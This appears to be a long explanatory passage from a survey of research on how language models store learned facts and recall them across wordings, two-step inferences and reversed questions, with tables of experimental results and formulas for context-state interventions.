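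Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions of these models were less faithful to the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps tended to be larger where the prediction depended on using one particular feature precisely, and smaller where many nearby clues suggested the same character.

The linear rule for capitals is also a simplified model. It predicted GPT-J's answers for most new countries. But when Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, linear rules often still recovered the stored fact and so failed to predict its answers.

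## Why a learned fact answers some wordings and not others

When GPT-J gives Oslo as England's capital, a false statement in the prompt has outweighed a fact that the model still stores. A model can also fail to produce a stored fact when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. A model that has learned "The capital of Veldoria is Tressin" may complete that sentence correctly every time and still produce something else after "- Capital of Veldoria:". Someone who tested it only with the second wording would conclude that it had never learned the fact.

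To study such failures, researchers use invented facts like this one, which let them control every wording that the model reads.

### Memorised but not extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order. They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies. They then trained it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it with the same questions about the other half.

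The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, and it could answer the questions it was trained on, which covered half of the people. For the other half, it got only 9.7% of the answers right. A network more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better.

Changing the biographies while keeping the facts the same raised accuracy. It reached 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. Rewording without shuffling gave 41%, and five shuffled copies of the same six sentences gave 70%.

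To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each detail from the model's final vectors at various points in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had apparently connected the employer to all the text before it, with a rule like "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question supplies only the person's name, so most of the cue is missing. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probes could predict all six details before any of them appeared in the text. The basic model did best on birth dates, at 33%, which fits this explanation because the birth date always came straight after the person's name.

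A model can answer most questions about people who don't have several biographies if other people in its training data do. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five biographies each and trained the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. So the model learned a way of storing facts from the celebrities' biographies and used it for the original people too.

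Mixing questions into the training from the start also worked, with 86.6% accuracy even for single biographies. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar advantage in three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text. They compared the vector a model forms while reading a fact in a biography with the one it forms when asked about the same fact. For one of the six details, the two vectors passed a similarity threshold for 76% of people after mixed training, but for only 20% when the biographies came before the questions. Below the threshold, recall usually failed. Zhang and colleagues chose the directions along which they compared the vectors partly by how well those directions separated failures from successes, so the sharp threshold is less impressive than it looks.

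### Memorising first and adding the meaning later

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained in two phases. In the first, the model memorises pairs of names with a meaningless new token between them, such as "Gene Finley", the token, "Cody Ross". Each of five relations, including capitals, has its own token and 100 invented pairs. In the second phase, the model is trained on ordinary prompts about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

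After 20 rounds of memorisation, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered ordinary prompts correctly 36% of the time. One round of training on half of the pairs, with a single wording per relation, raised this to 76% across ten other wordings. When the pairs matched invented books with their authors, eight rounds of training on just one pair in one wording were enough for the model to answer correctly for all 100 books in that wording and for 76% in the others. In those other wordings, though, it gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.36, so it was less certain than its accuracy suggests.

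More memorisation made the second phase more effective. With 50 pairs of authors and books in that phase, accuracy in new wordings was 35% after three rounds of memorisation, 89% after six and 98% after ten. The effect also extended to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was in English.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the second phase gives the token a meaning. The model's vectors for prompts with the token became more similar to those for new wordings of the same relation (cosine similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.71), but not to those for unrelated prompts (it stayed at 0.50). An experiment with a malicious second phase shows that the memorised link itself determines little. After the model had memorised who was whose mother, the researchers trained it on false statements that the mother abused her child for 50 of the pairs. The model extended the accusation to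 the other 50 pairs, while still answering the harmless question correctly.

These results seem to contradict those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose model couldn't make up for bad storage with later practice. The results probably differ because only a name and a token come before the answer when Wu and colleagues' model memorises a pair, so there is no birth date or university to connect the answer to. Their model had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text beforehand, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had been trained only on biographies.

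### The same new facts after different earlier training

If practice with questions comes after the facts, it might strengthen weakly learned facts as well as teach the model to respond to questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two by putting the practice first and using other facts for it. They trained two copies of a model in two stages:

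1. In *request-form training*, both copies read the same 1,000 invented country-capital pairs. The *statement-only model* reads them only as sentences like "The capital of A is B." The *five-form model* also reads "Capital of A: B.", "Name the capital of A: B.", a question with its answer and a short dialogue.
2. In *target-fact training*, both copies read 1,000 new pairs, all as statements. The training text is identical for both.

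Most of the experiments used Pythia-410M, a network with 24 layers and 410 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text. Both copies trained on the same amount of text in the first stage and on each target fact about eleven times in the second. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the target facts in eight request forms. They counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right capital. The figures are averages over eight repetitions of the whole training.

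| Request form | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |

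Both models read the new facts in exactly the same text and learned them in that wording. On the list form, "- Capital of X:", the statement-only model failed every time and the five-form model almost never did, so the difference must come from the first stage. The five-form model hadn't learned the facts more firmly, because both models gave the right answer about the same probability after "The capital of X is". The statement-only model still scored 0.000 on the list form after four times as much training on the new facts.

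The five-form model had learned to answer a family of similar requests, rather than any request for a capital. Its successes were on forms very close to ones it had practised, such as the list form, which is "Capital of X:" with a dash in front. The earlier training helped little on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no two consecutive tokens with any practised form. On "The city that is the capital of X is", the five-form model even did worse.

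What the model had learned in the first stage didn't depend on the facts being true, or even on their being about capitals. In another version of that stage, Jang and colleagues gave every country the capital of a different one. After learning the new facts as statements, the model still scored 0.639 on the list form and 0.724 on "The capital of X:". When the first stage was about currencies, the scores were 0.900 and 0.987. The wrong capitals may not have caused the lower scores, because that version also used only one request form and a different amount of text.

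Practice during the second stage also raised accuracy on the list form. When 5% of the target facts appeared in all five forms, accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.381 for facts that appeared only as statements. At 20%, it was 0.744. When the 5% appeared as paraphrased statements instead of in the five forms, accuracy was only 0.003.

### The words just before the answer

Changing the colon in "- Capital of X:" to "is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0.000 to 0.948. Jang and colleagues tested the effect of a prompt's final words on sixteen wordings that they had fixed in advance. For each wording, they counted how many words at the end matched the end of "The capital of X is", with the country's name counting as one word. "The capital city of X is" matches in three words, "of X is", and "X's capital is" matches only in "is". Average accuracy was 0.02 for one matching word, 0.42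 for two, 0.59 for three and 0.97 for four.

Wordings without the word "capital" did worse than the count suggests. "The capital in X is" scored 0.891, but "The chief city in X is" scored only 0.085. A country's chief city need not be its capital, so that low score may not be a failure. "The seat of government for X is" is a clearer failure, at 0.164. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before every request made little difference, and the same wordings succeeded and failed as before.

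Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the *context state*, the model's internal vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces the answer.

### Swapping the context state

They first gave the statement-only model the list form, but replaced its context state with the one from "The capital of X is" for the same country. When they made this swap after the fourth layer, accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse swap, which put the list form's state into "The capital of X is", lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. Accuracy on the list form did not recover when they used a random vector of the same length or made the swap at the country's name. The fact was therefore available in the model, and the context state determined whether the model produced it.

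A state from a prompt about a different country restored the correct capital almost as often, in 95.1% of cases. It didn't usually make the model name the other country's capital, presumably because the last position has not yet received the information about the country in this early layer. In larger models, that information arrives well after the relation. States from "The currency of X is" and "The population of X is" also restored the capital, in 94.6% and 92.8% of cases. These two results are weaker evidence than they seem, because training had given the invented countries no currencies or populations for the model to name instead.

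An early swap is also close to rewriting the prompt. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position represents only the final token, so swapping it amounts to changing ":" to "is". This remains largely true after four layers, when the state from "The weather today is" restored 0.734 of the answers, but not after six, when it restored only 0.018. States from prompts that named a country still restored between 0.70 and 0.78 after six layers. By then the useful state contains more than the word "is", though apparently nothing specific to one country.

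Much of the effect comes from a single direction. To find it, Jang and colleagues used prompts that don't mention capitals, and averaged over $n = 300$ country names $c$:

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\Big[h(\text{“The value of } c \text{ is”}) - h(\text{“The value of } c\text{:”})\Big]$$

where $h$ is the context state at an early layer. They then added this direction to the context state of a failing request:

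$$h' = h + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the average difference between the context states of "The capital of X is" and the failing form, so the added vector's length matches that difference. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.921 on the list form and from 0.024 to 0.983 on "The capital of X:".

Adding all of $r$ restored 0.945 of the answers on the list form. When the researchers removed the direction $u$ from $r$ and kept the length of $r$ the same, adding $r$ restored only 0.010. When they instead removed random directions at the same angle to $r$, it restored 0.151 on average, so $u$ in particular matters. A direction built from people's names instead of countries worked almost equally well for capitals, at 0.910. For birth years, the direction from people gave 0.971 and the one from countries gave 0.969.

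The direction $u$ represents the difference between a request that ends in "is" and one that ends in a colon. The statement-only model had learned to give the new capitals only after "is", and moving its state in that direction let it give them after a colon.

### Shifting the state while the model learns

The five-form model appears not to need such help. Jang and colleagues compared its context states for "The capital of X is" and the list form, and found that they stayed similar through the later layers. In the statement-only model, they diverged. This could explain why the five-form model can use a fact it learned in one form to answer in the other, but the similarity might also be a side effect of successful recall.

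An intervention during learning tests this more directly. Jang and colleagues took the statement-only model after the first stage and calculated, for a request form $f$,

$$d_f = \bar{h}^{f} - \bar{h}^{\text{statement}}$$

from the average context states on facts from the first stage. During target-fact training, they added $d_f$ to the context state just before the capital in each statement. For each line they chose at random between the list form, "Capital of X:", the question form and no shift. The training sentences themselves stayed the same. Afterwards they tested the model without any intervention.

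| Shift during learning | Capitals, Pythia-410M | Capitals, Pythia-1.4B | Capitals, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Birth years, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.482 | 0.246 |
| In a random direction | 0.100 | 0.332 | 0.722 | 0.445 |
| Towards other request forms | 0.943 | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.983 |

The figures are accuracies on "The capital of X:" and its equivalent for birth years. This form was not used to calculate the shifts, though it ends in a colon like the forms that were. Accuracy on the original statements hardly changed. For Pythia-410M's capitals, the shift also gave higher accuracy than writing 20% of the target facts in all five forms, which gave 0.880 on the same test.

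This is the best evidence that the network's state during learning affects which requests it can later answer. Training adjusts the network to produce "Tressin" from its current state. If that state is always typical of a sentence ending in "is", the answer becomes available mainly in similar states. The shift makes the states more varied without changing the text.

### Where the three designs agree

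The designs differ in what comes before the answer during training and in when the model practises requests.

| | Invented biographies | Meaningless token | Two-stage capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the start | Untrained | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on ordinary text |
| Before the answer in training | A name and up to five other sentences | A name and one token | One short statement |
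| Practice with requests | After the facts | After the facts | Before the facts |
| What the researchers changed | Five varied biographies instead of one | Practice in one wording on half of the pairs | Practice in five forms on other facts |
| Accuracy before and after the change | 9.7% to 96.6% | 36% to 76% | 0% to 97.7% |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tests differ greatly. But in all three experiments, a model that could reproduce its facts almost perfectly in the training wording did badly in other wordings. In all three, practice on some facts also let the model recall other facts in wordings it had never seen them in, so a model evidently doesn't have to learn every fact in every wording.

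Paraphrases helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model greatly and Jang and colleagues' model hardly at all, probably because the two models had different problems. With only one biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's model stored a person's employer in a form that the name alone couldn't retrieve. Varied biographies solved that problem, and the practice questions then taught the model to answer questions. In Jang and colleagues' capitals experiment, the country's name always came just before the answer, so storage was probably fine. The model lacked practice with requests ending in a colon, which paraphrased statements didn't provide.

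More repetition didn't help the statement-only model with the list form, but it made Wu and colleagues' second phase much more effective. So a well-memorised fact may be easier to connect to new wordings, but repetition alone isn't enough to connect it.

### From one failed request to a class of requests

Someone who traces only the model's failure on "- Capital of Veldoria:" might find that the colon led to a context state that didn't produce "Tressin". That would explain this one output well, but it wouldn't show whether the model fails on colons in general or just learned this fact badly.

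The experiments with context states suggest that a model that has learned facts only as statements ending in "is" should fail to give them after a colon, whatever the fact or relation. Moving the context state in a single direction should fix this, even if the direction comes from prompts about something else. Jang and colleagues confirmed these predictions on facts they hadn't used to calculate the direction. When they trained Pythia-410M on five relations at once, the statement-only model scored 0.004 on the list form for currencies and 0.001 for the founders of organisations, while the five-form model scored 0.989 on both. Birth years were a partial exception, at 0.344, because the model tends to produce years after a colon anyway.

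This makes it a generalising explanation, but it predicts whether the model gives the answer, not what the answer is. It also leaves some differences between wordings unexplained. "The capital in X is" and "The capital city for X is" both share their last two words with the training sentence, yet the first scored 0.891 and the second 0.546. To apply the explanation to another model, a researcher also needs to know which endings that model has learned to handle.

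The statement-only version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list form, and adding the direction raised this to 0.993. But the full difference vector $r$ still worked 94% of the time after Jang and colleagues removed that direction from it. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on statements to only 0.550, compared with 0.023 in Pythia-410M. Qwen seems to have other ways of handling the list form, which it probably learned before the experiment began. Not every newer model does, since Llama-3.2-1B started at only 0.048.

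The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. They learned the new facts from short, uniform sentences, which is very different from how a large model learns about France. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that larger models or instruction tuning could change the result.

### Models trained to answer questions

Instruction tuning trains a model on many requests with suitable answers, so it resembles the first stage on a much larger scale. Jang and colleagues cite a supporting 2024 result by Zhengbao Jiang and others, who found that models were better at answering questions about new documents if they had been instruction-tuned before being trained on those documents.

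The form of the new text can still matter a great deal. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its original training. The model then answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. In a larger set of experiments, they taught the model facts in several formats, with roughly the same amount of text per fact. Questions with answers were among the best formats and articles among the worst. The model even filled gaps in articles better after training on questions than after training on articles. This fits the experiments with invented people, although the articles also contained far more facts, which alone made learning harder.

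Adding facts in the wrong format can also make a model worse at following instructions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that training instruction-tuned models on plain sentences strongly degraded this ability, and that presenting every sentence as a user message avoided the problem.

Wu and colleagues tested eight models, including instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and all eight improved considerably after the second phase. So instruction tuning alone doesn't enable a model to recall memorised pairs for every request, at least when a meaningless token stands for the relation.

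The broadest evidence on facts from ordinary training comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that include the original text leading up to it. They count it as *known* if the model answers all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. With $g(q)$ as the share of correct answers to a question $q$,

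$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E$ contains the two tasks with the original text and $Q$ the four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall 26–34%. When the models could reason before answering, that share fell to 11–12%. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how they are defined, not from a failure to access encoded facts. Encoding a fact requires passing at least one of two tests, while knowing it requires passing all of four. If a model passed each test independently with a probability of 90%, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Results on the same fact are surely not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

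Wording doesn't seem to be the main reason these models fail to recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. Recall failed more often for rare facts and for questions that reversed the direction in which the fact was originally stated. However, the tests compared overall performance, so they could miss facts that a model recalls with only one wording, if the facts recalled only with Wikipedia-like wording were about as common as those recalled only with natural wording.

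Both versions were also normal questions, which instruction-tuned models are trained on extensively. In a chat, the software usually adds the same markers after every user message, so the last tokens before the answer are the same whatever the user wrote. That may protect chat models from the failures that Jang and colleagues found. A harder test would have a chat model list countries and their capitals, with each capital following a colon in the model's own text.

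## From learned facts to answers that follow from them

The right answer to any prompt asking for the capital of Veldoria is "Tressin", which training has already made more likely after the country's name. Other questions have answers that never appeared with their subject in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on the sentence "Ines Falk has moved to Tokyo". The question "Which city does Ines live in now?" only asks for the same fact in new words, because its answer is in the training sentence. If the developer asks what language Ines's neighbours speak, the answer, "Japanese", isn't in that sentence. The model has to retrieve Tokyo and use it to look up a language, although in training it only had to produce the word "Tokyo".

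The answer isn't certain either, since Ines's neighbours might all be Korean. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) distinguish entailment, where a new fact must be true if the known ones are, from statistical generalisation, where it is only likely. Most experiments on such inferences avoid this uncertainty by using questions with one obvious answer.

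### Storing, recalling and applying a fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose that a model gets from Ines to "Japanese" through three groups of components, which they call *extractive structures*:

1. Training on the sentence about Ines changes weights throughout the network, but only the changes in a few *informative components* matter for the later question. These components store the link from Ines to Tokyo.
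2. When the question arrives, *upstream components* turn the words "Ines Falk" into a vector that triggers the stored link.
3. *Downstream components* receive the result, Tokyo, and look up its language.

The upstream and downstream components did their jobs before anyone mentioned Ines, so training on her sentence doesn't have to change them.

To find the three groups, Feng and colleagues compare the model before and after training. Let $R$ be the log-probability that the original model gives to "Japanese" after the question. The informative score of a component $C$ is the gain from giving only that component its new weights $W'_C$:

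$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

If $R$ rises from −6 to −4, the score is 2. For the downstream score, the component keeps its old weights but receives the input $z'_C$ that it would get if the earlier layers had their new ones:

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

Here $y_C$ is the component's output and $f_C$ is the function it computes. A high score means an unchanged component can already turn the new information into "Japanese". The upstream score measures how much more the answer depends on a component's output once the later layers have their new weights. Feng and colleagues estimate all three scores with gradients, much as edge attribution patching does for connections.

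OLMo-7B, an open model, stored a person's city mainly in MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the person's name. MLPs and attention heads in the late layers, at the last position, produced the answer that followed from the city. This fits the Dallas graph, in which Texas features came between the city and the answer.

### The same fact in different layers

An earlier version of the work, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, tested whether the location of a fact matters. The researchers paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities and trained OLMo-7B on one of two kinds of fact. In one dataset, the model learned where each person lives and was asked for the language of that person's city. In the other, it learned each city's mayor and was asked for the mayor of the city with a certain landmark, such as Tokyo's Senso-ji temple. The new fact is the first step in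 answering the language question and the last step in answering the landmark question.

The researchers then either reset some layers to their original weights after training, or froze those layers during training so that the model had to store the facts elsewhere. The figures are the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where zero is perfect. The untrained model scored between 9 and 10.

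| Layers | Person's city | Language of that city | City's mayor | Mayor, from a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two thirds reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last third reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First two thirds frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last third frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

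With the first two thirds of its layers frozen, the model stored each person's city in the last third and recalled it perfectly, but it was poor at naming the language. A transformer runs its layers in order, so if the model only retrieves Tokyo in a late layer, few layers remain in which to look up the language. For the landmark question, the mayor needs to be stored in late layers instead, because early layers run before the model has identified Tokyo from the temple.

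Two models can therefore recall a fact equally well but differ in what they can infer from it. This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer. Such edits change the direct answer regardless of the layer, but they don't necessarily change the answers that follow from it.

The test is lenient, though, because "Japanese" can rank first among 20 languages and still be an unlikely continuation. Feng and colleagues also report that this kind of inference often appears only at certain learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. They focused on the rates where it was most reliable.

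### Facts before consequences

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can have downstream components that fit a fact it hasn't learned yet because these components develop when it is trained on consequences of facts it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned that a certain author lives in Tokyo and is then trained on text saying that people in the author's city speak Japanese. This training can strengthen a route from the stored city to the language, and the same route later works for Ines. If the model is trained on the consequence first, it has no stored city to start from and can only memorise the answer.

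This predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test it, the researchers invented two relations. Each person "daxes" a city and "wugs" an animal. The city determines the animal, so anyone who daxes Tokyo wugs the tiger. They trained the model on both relations for 80 people, in three different orders. Then they taught it which cities 20 new people dax and asked which animals these people wug.

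The model could infer the animals if it was trained on the facts about cities before the facts about animals, or on both mixed together. It could not if all the facts about animals came first, although it learned both sets equally well in every order. Feng and colleagues found this effect in OLMo-7B and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size.

They also tried to move the new route from one model to another. If $W_F$ are the weights after training on the cities and $W_{F,A}$ those after further training on the animals, the difference $W_{F,A} - W_F$ should contain the route from city to animal. The researchers added it to a model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people:

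$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,A} - W_F)$$

The average rank of the animals that followed from the *new* cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The original animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the difference contained some memorised answers too. When the researchers instead added the weight change from learning the animals alone, the model gave the original animals (average rank 0.43) and hardly improved on the new ones (8.38).

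### Two-step questions answered at once

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used a stricter test, in which the model has to produce the answer without writing anything first. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct facts about invented people, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked two-step questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. This is still good evidence of inference, because the people were invented.

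The models failed when both facts were new. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings for each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-step question, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in, with its answer. On the two-step questions for the other 243, all four models they tested, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance.

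This is compatible with the experiment on daxing, where the route from city to animal also seemed new. The 20 new people in that experiment shared their cities with the first 80, so the model had already used "Tokyo, therefore tiger" as the last step of an inference. In the marriage experiment, each spouse belonged to only one chain, so the model had learned Hay's birthplace but had never had to infer it from Russ.

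Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on invented symbols. The model learned every fact individually, but was trained on two-step questions that used only some of them. It could answer a new two-step question if the *second* fact had appeared in the two-step training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had not appeared there, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

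The cause seems to be how the eight layers divide the work. When the model answers a one-step question, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map could reproduce this conversion almost perfectly. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up facts, which a two-step question requires them to do after the lower layers have found the intermediate answer. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share weights and ran the network twice, it could answer all the types of question.

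This may also be why accuracy stayed at chance when Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24. The layers were in the right order, but the later ones had still learned to find Hay's birthplace from the word "Hay" in the text, not from a vector produced inside the network.

For Ines, the second fact is that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. A large model has presumably used this fact in many inferences about other people, so it has a fair chance of answering correctly. If she had moved to Tressin instead, and the developer had also invented the language spoken there, the model would probably fail.

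### Being able to say Tokyo without being able to use it

Even when the second fact is familiar, the success rate is only 20%. To help explain this, Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that ordinary training stores Tokyo as a word to say, while the second step needs it as a place to look up facts about. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar mismatch.

Shi taught three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters false facts, for example that someone is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled 97–100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions. They correctly answered 51–54% of the same kinds of question when these relied on their original facts. Many wrong answers gave the result of the first step, which in this example would be Japan.

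After training, the middle-layer vector at the end of a phrase like "her country of citizenship" was still about as far from the model's usual vector for the new country as it had been before. Shi replaced it with the vector that the original model forms when it reads the country's name in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on questions phrased as unfinished sentences from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the model had learned the facts. Substituting a vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy in any model, so the gain depended on using the right country. The model could take the second step once it had a usable input, which training had not provided.

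Shi then built the correction into training. Let $h$ be the vector at the end of the phrase and $e$ the original model's vector for the new country's name in the same layer. An additional penalty pulls them together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

Another penalty keeps the vectors for other people where they were. Accuracy on two-step questions rose to between 62% and 71% without any training on such questions. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. It was 67% when the question named the real thing directly. Pulling $h$ towards the direction that makes the model *output* the country's name didn't help.

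These results weaken the idea that models of this size can't reason with newly learned facts. But the scoring counts any answer that contains the right name as correct. When Shi also rejected answers that named the intermediate or the old answer, accuracy was 45–53%, which still exceeded the models' accuracy on their original facts. The second fact was always one the model already knew, so the correction may not help with Tressin and its invented language.

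The repair also addresses a different fault from the one Zhang and colleagues found. In their small model, the intermediate answer was correct but the upper layers couldn't use it, whereas in Shi's models the later step worked but the intermediate answer was wrong. A researcher who sees only that a model fails to output "Japanese" can't tell which of these happened.

### Writing down the intermediate step

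A model that can reason in writing before it answers avoids both problems. Once it writes "Ines lives in Tokyo", Tokyo is in the text, and naming the language spoken there takes only one step. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models that failed at "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" usually succeeded when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay, even though both facts were new and the models had learned them separately.

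The model could also give some direct answers when the two facts appeared together in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with the shared training document is weaker evidence of a two-step inference, because the model may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

Written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues report that models struggled greatly to apply newly taught facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. It is also hard to tell from real-world questions how much the largest models still need written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues found that it may make less difference as models grow, but larger models may also have memorised more of the answers.

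### From the flat back to Ines

A model trained on the sentence "Ines Falk has moved into the flat above the Kanda bakery" may learn to say where Ines lives, but it will probably not be able to say who lives above the bakery. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

They trained GPT-3 on invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description did. The largest model had these accuracies on new wordings:

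| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Berglund and colleagues also included other people whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping that the model would learn that facts can be reversed. Similar examples had enabled a model to answer new forms of request about invented capitals, but here they had no effect.

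The training objective suggests why. A model that predicts text from left to right splits the probability of a text into one factor for each token:

$$p(x^1, \dots, x^L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

For the sentence about Ines, one factor rewards predicting the bakery after her name, but none rewards predicting her name after the bakery. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the training signal therefore works in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues suspect that training changes the model's vector for Ines to include information about the flat, without changing the vector for the flat.

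If the sentence is in the prompt, a model can reverse it easily because it can attend to both names. If the sentence isn't in the prompt, written reasoning is unlikely to help, since the model would have to retrieve Ines's name before it could write down where she lives.

Models trained with other objectives do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which is trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

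But these models may be learning each fact twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal works only if training also explicitly makes the model predict the name that comes first, and found little evidence of a single representation that serves both directions. Such a model can name who lives above the bakery because it was trained to predict that name, not because it inferred the answer from where Ines lives.

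Ordinary models can also answer many reversed questions, since famous facts appear on the web in both orders. The failure shows up with rarer facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but it could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%.

### Finding a city from its distances

Now suppose that the training data never names the city where Ines lives and only includes thousands of statements about how far her home is from other cities. One distance places her home on a circle around a known city. A second usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which one is right. Someone with a globe could work out that she lives in Tokyo.

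Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave GPT-3.5 this task, replacing the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels like "City 50337". They trained ten copies of the model on about 5,000 statements per hidden city. The statements gave slightly inaccurate distances and compass directions to places at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no other information. When asked what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, although no training statement had named it. On multiple-choice questions about local food, which also require linking the city to its country, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

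Training encourages this, although it looks much harder than reversing a sentence. The model has already learned roughly how far Tokyo is from Sydney, Cairo and London. If it represents City 50337 as something like Tokyo, its predictions improve on thousands of statements, and the same representation helps it answer questions about the city's name and food. By contrast, learning to recall Ines when the bakery is mentioned would not improve any prediction in the training text.

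After learning the outputs of an unnamed function for many inputs, models could also work out the input from the output. The researchers give a related explanation for this. Reversing a function like $x + 14$ uses arithmetic the model already knows, whereas the link between Daphne Barrington and her film is arbitrary.

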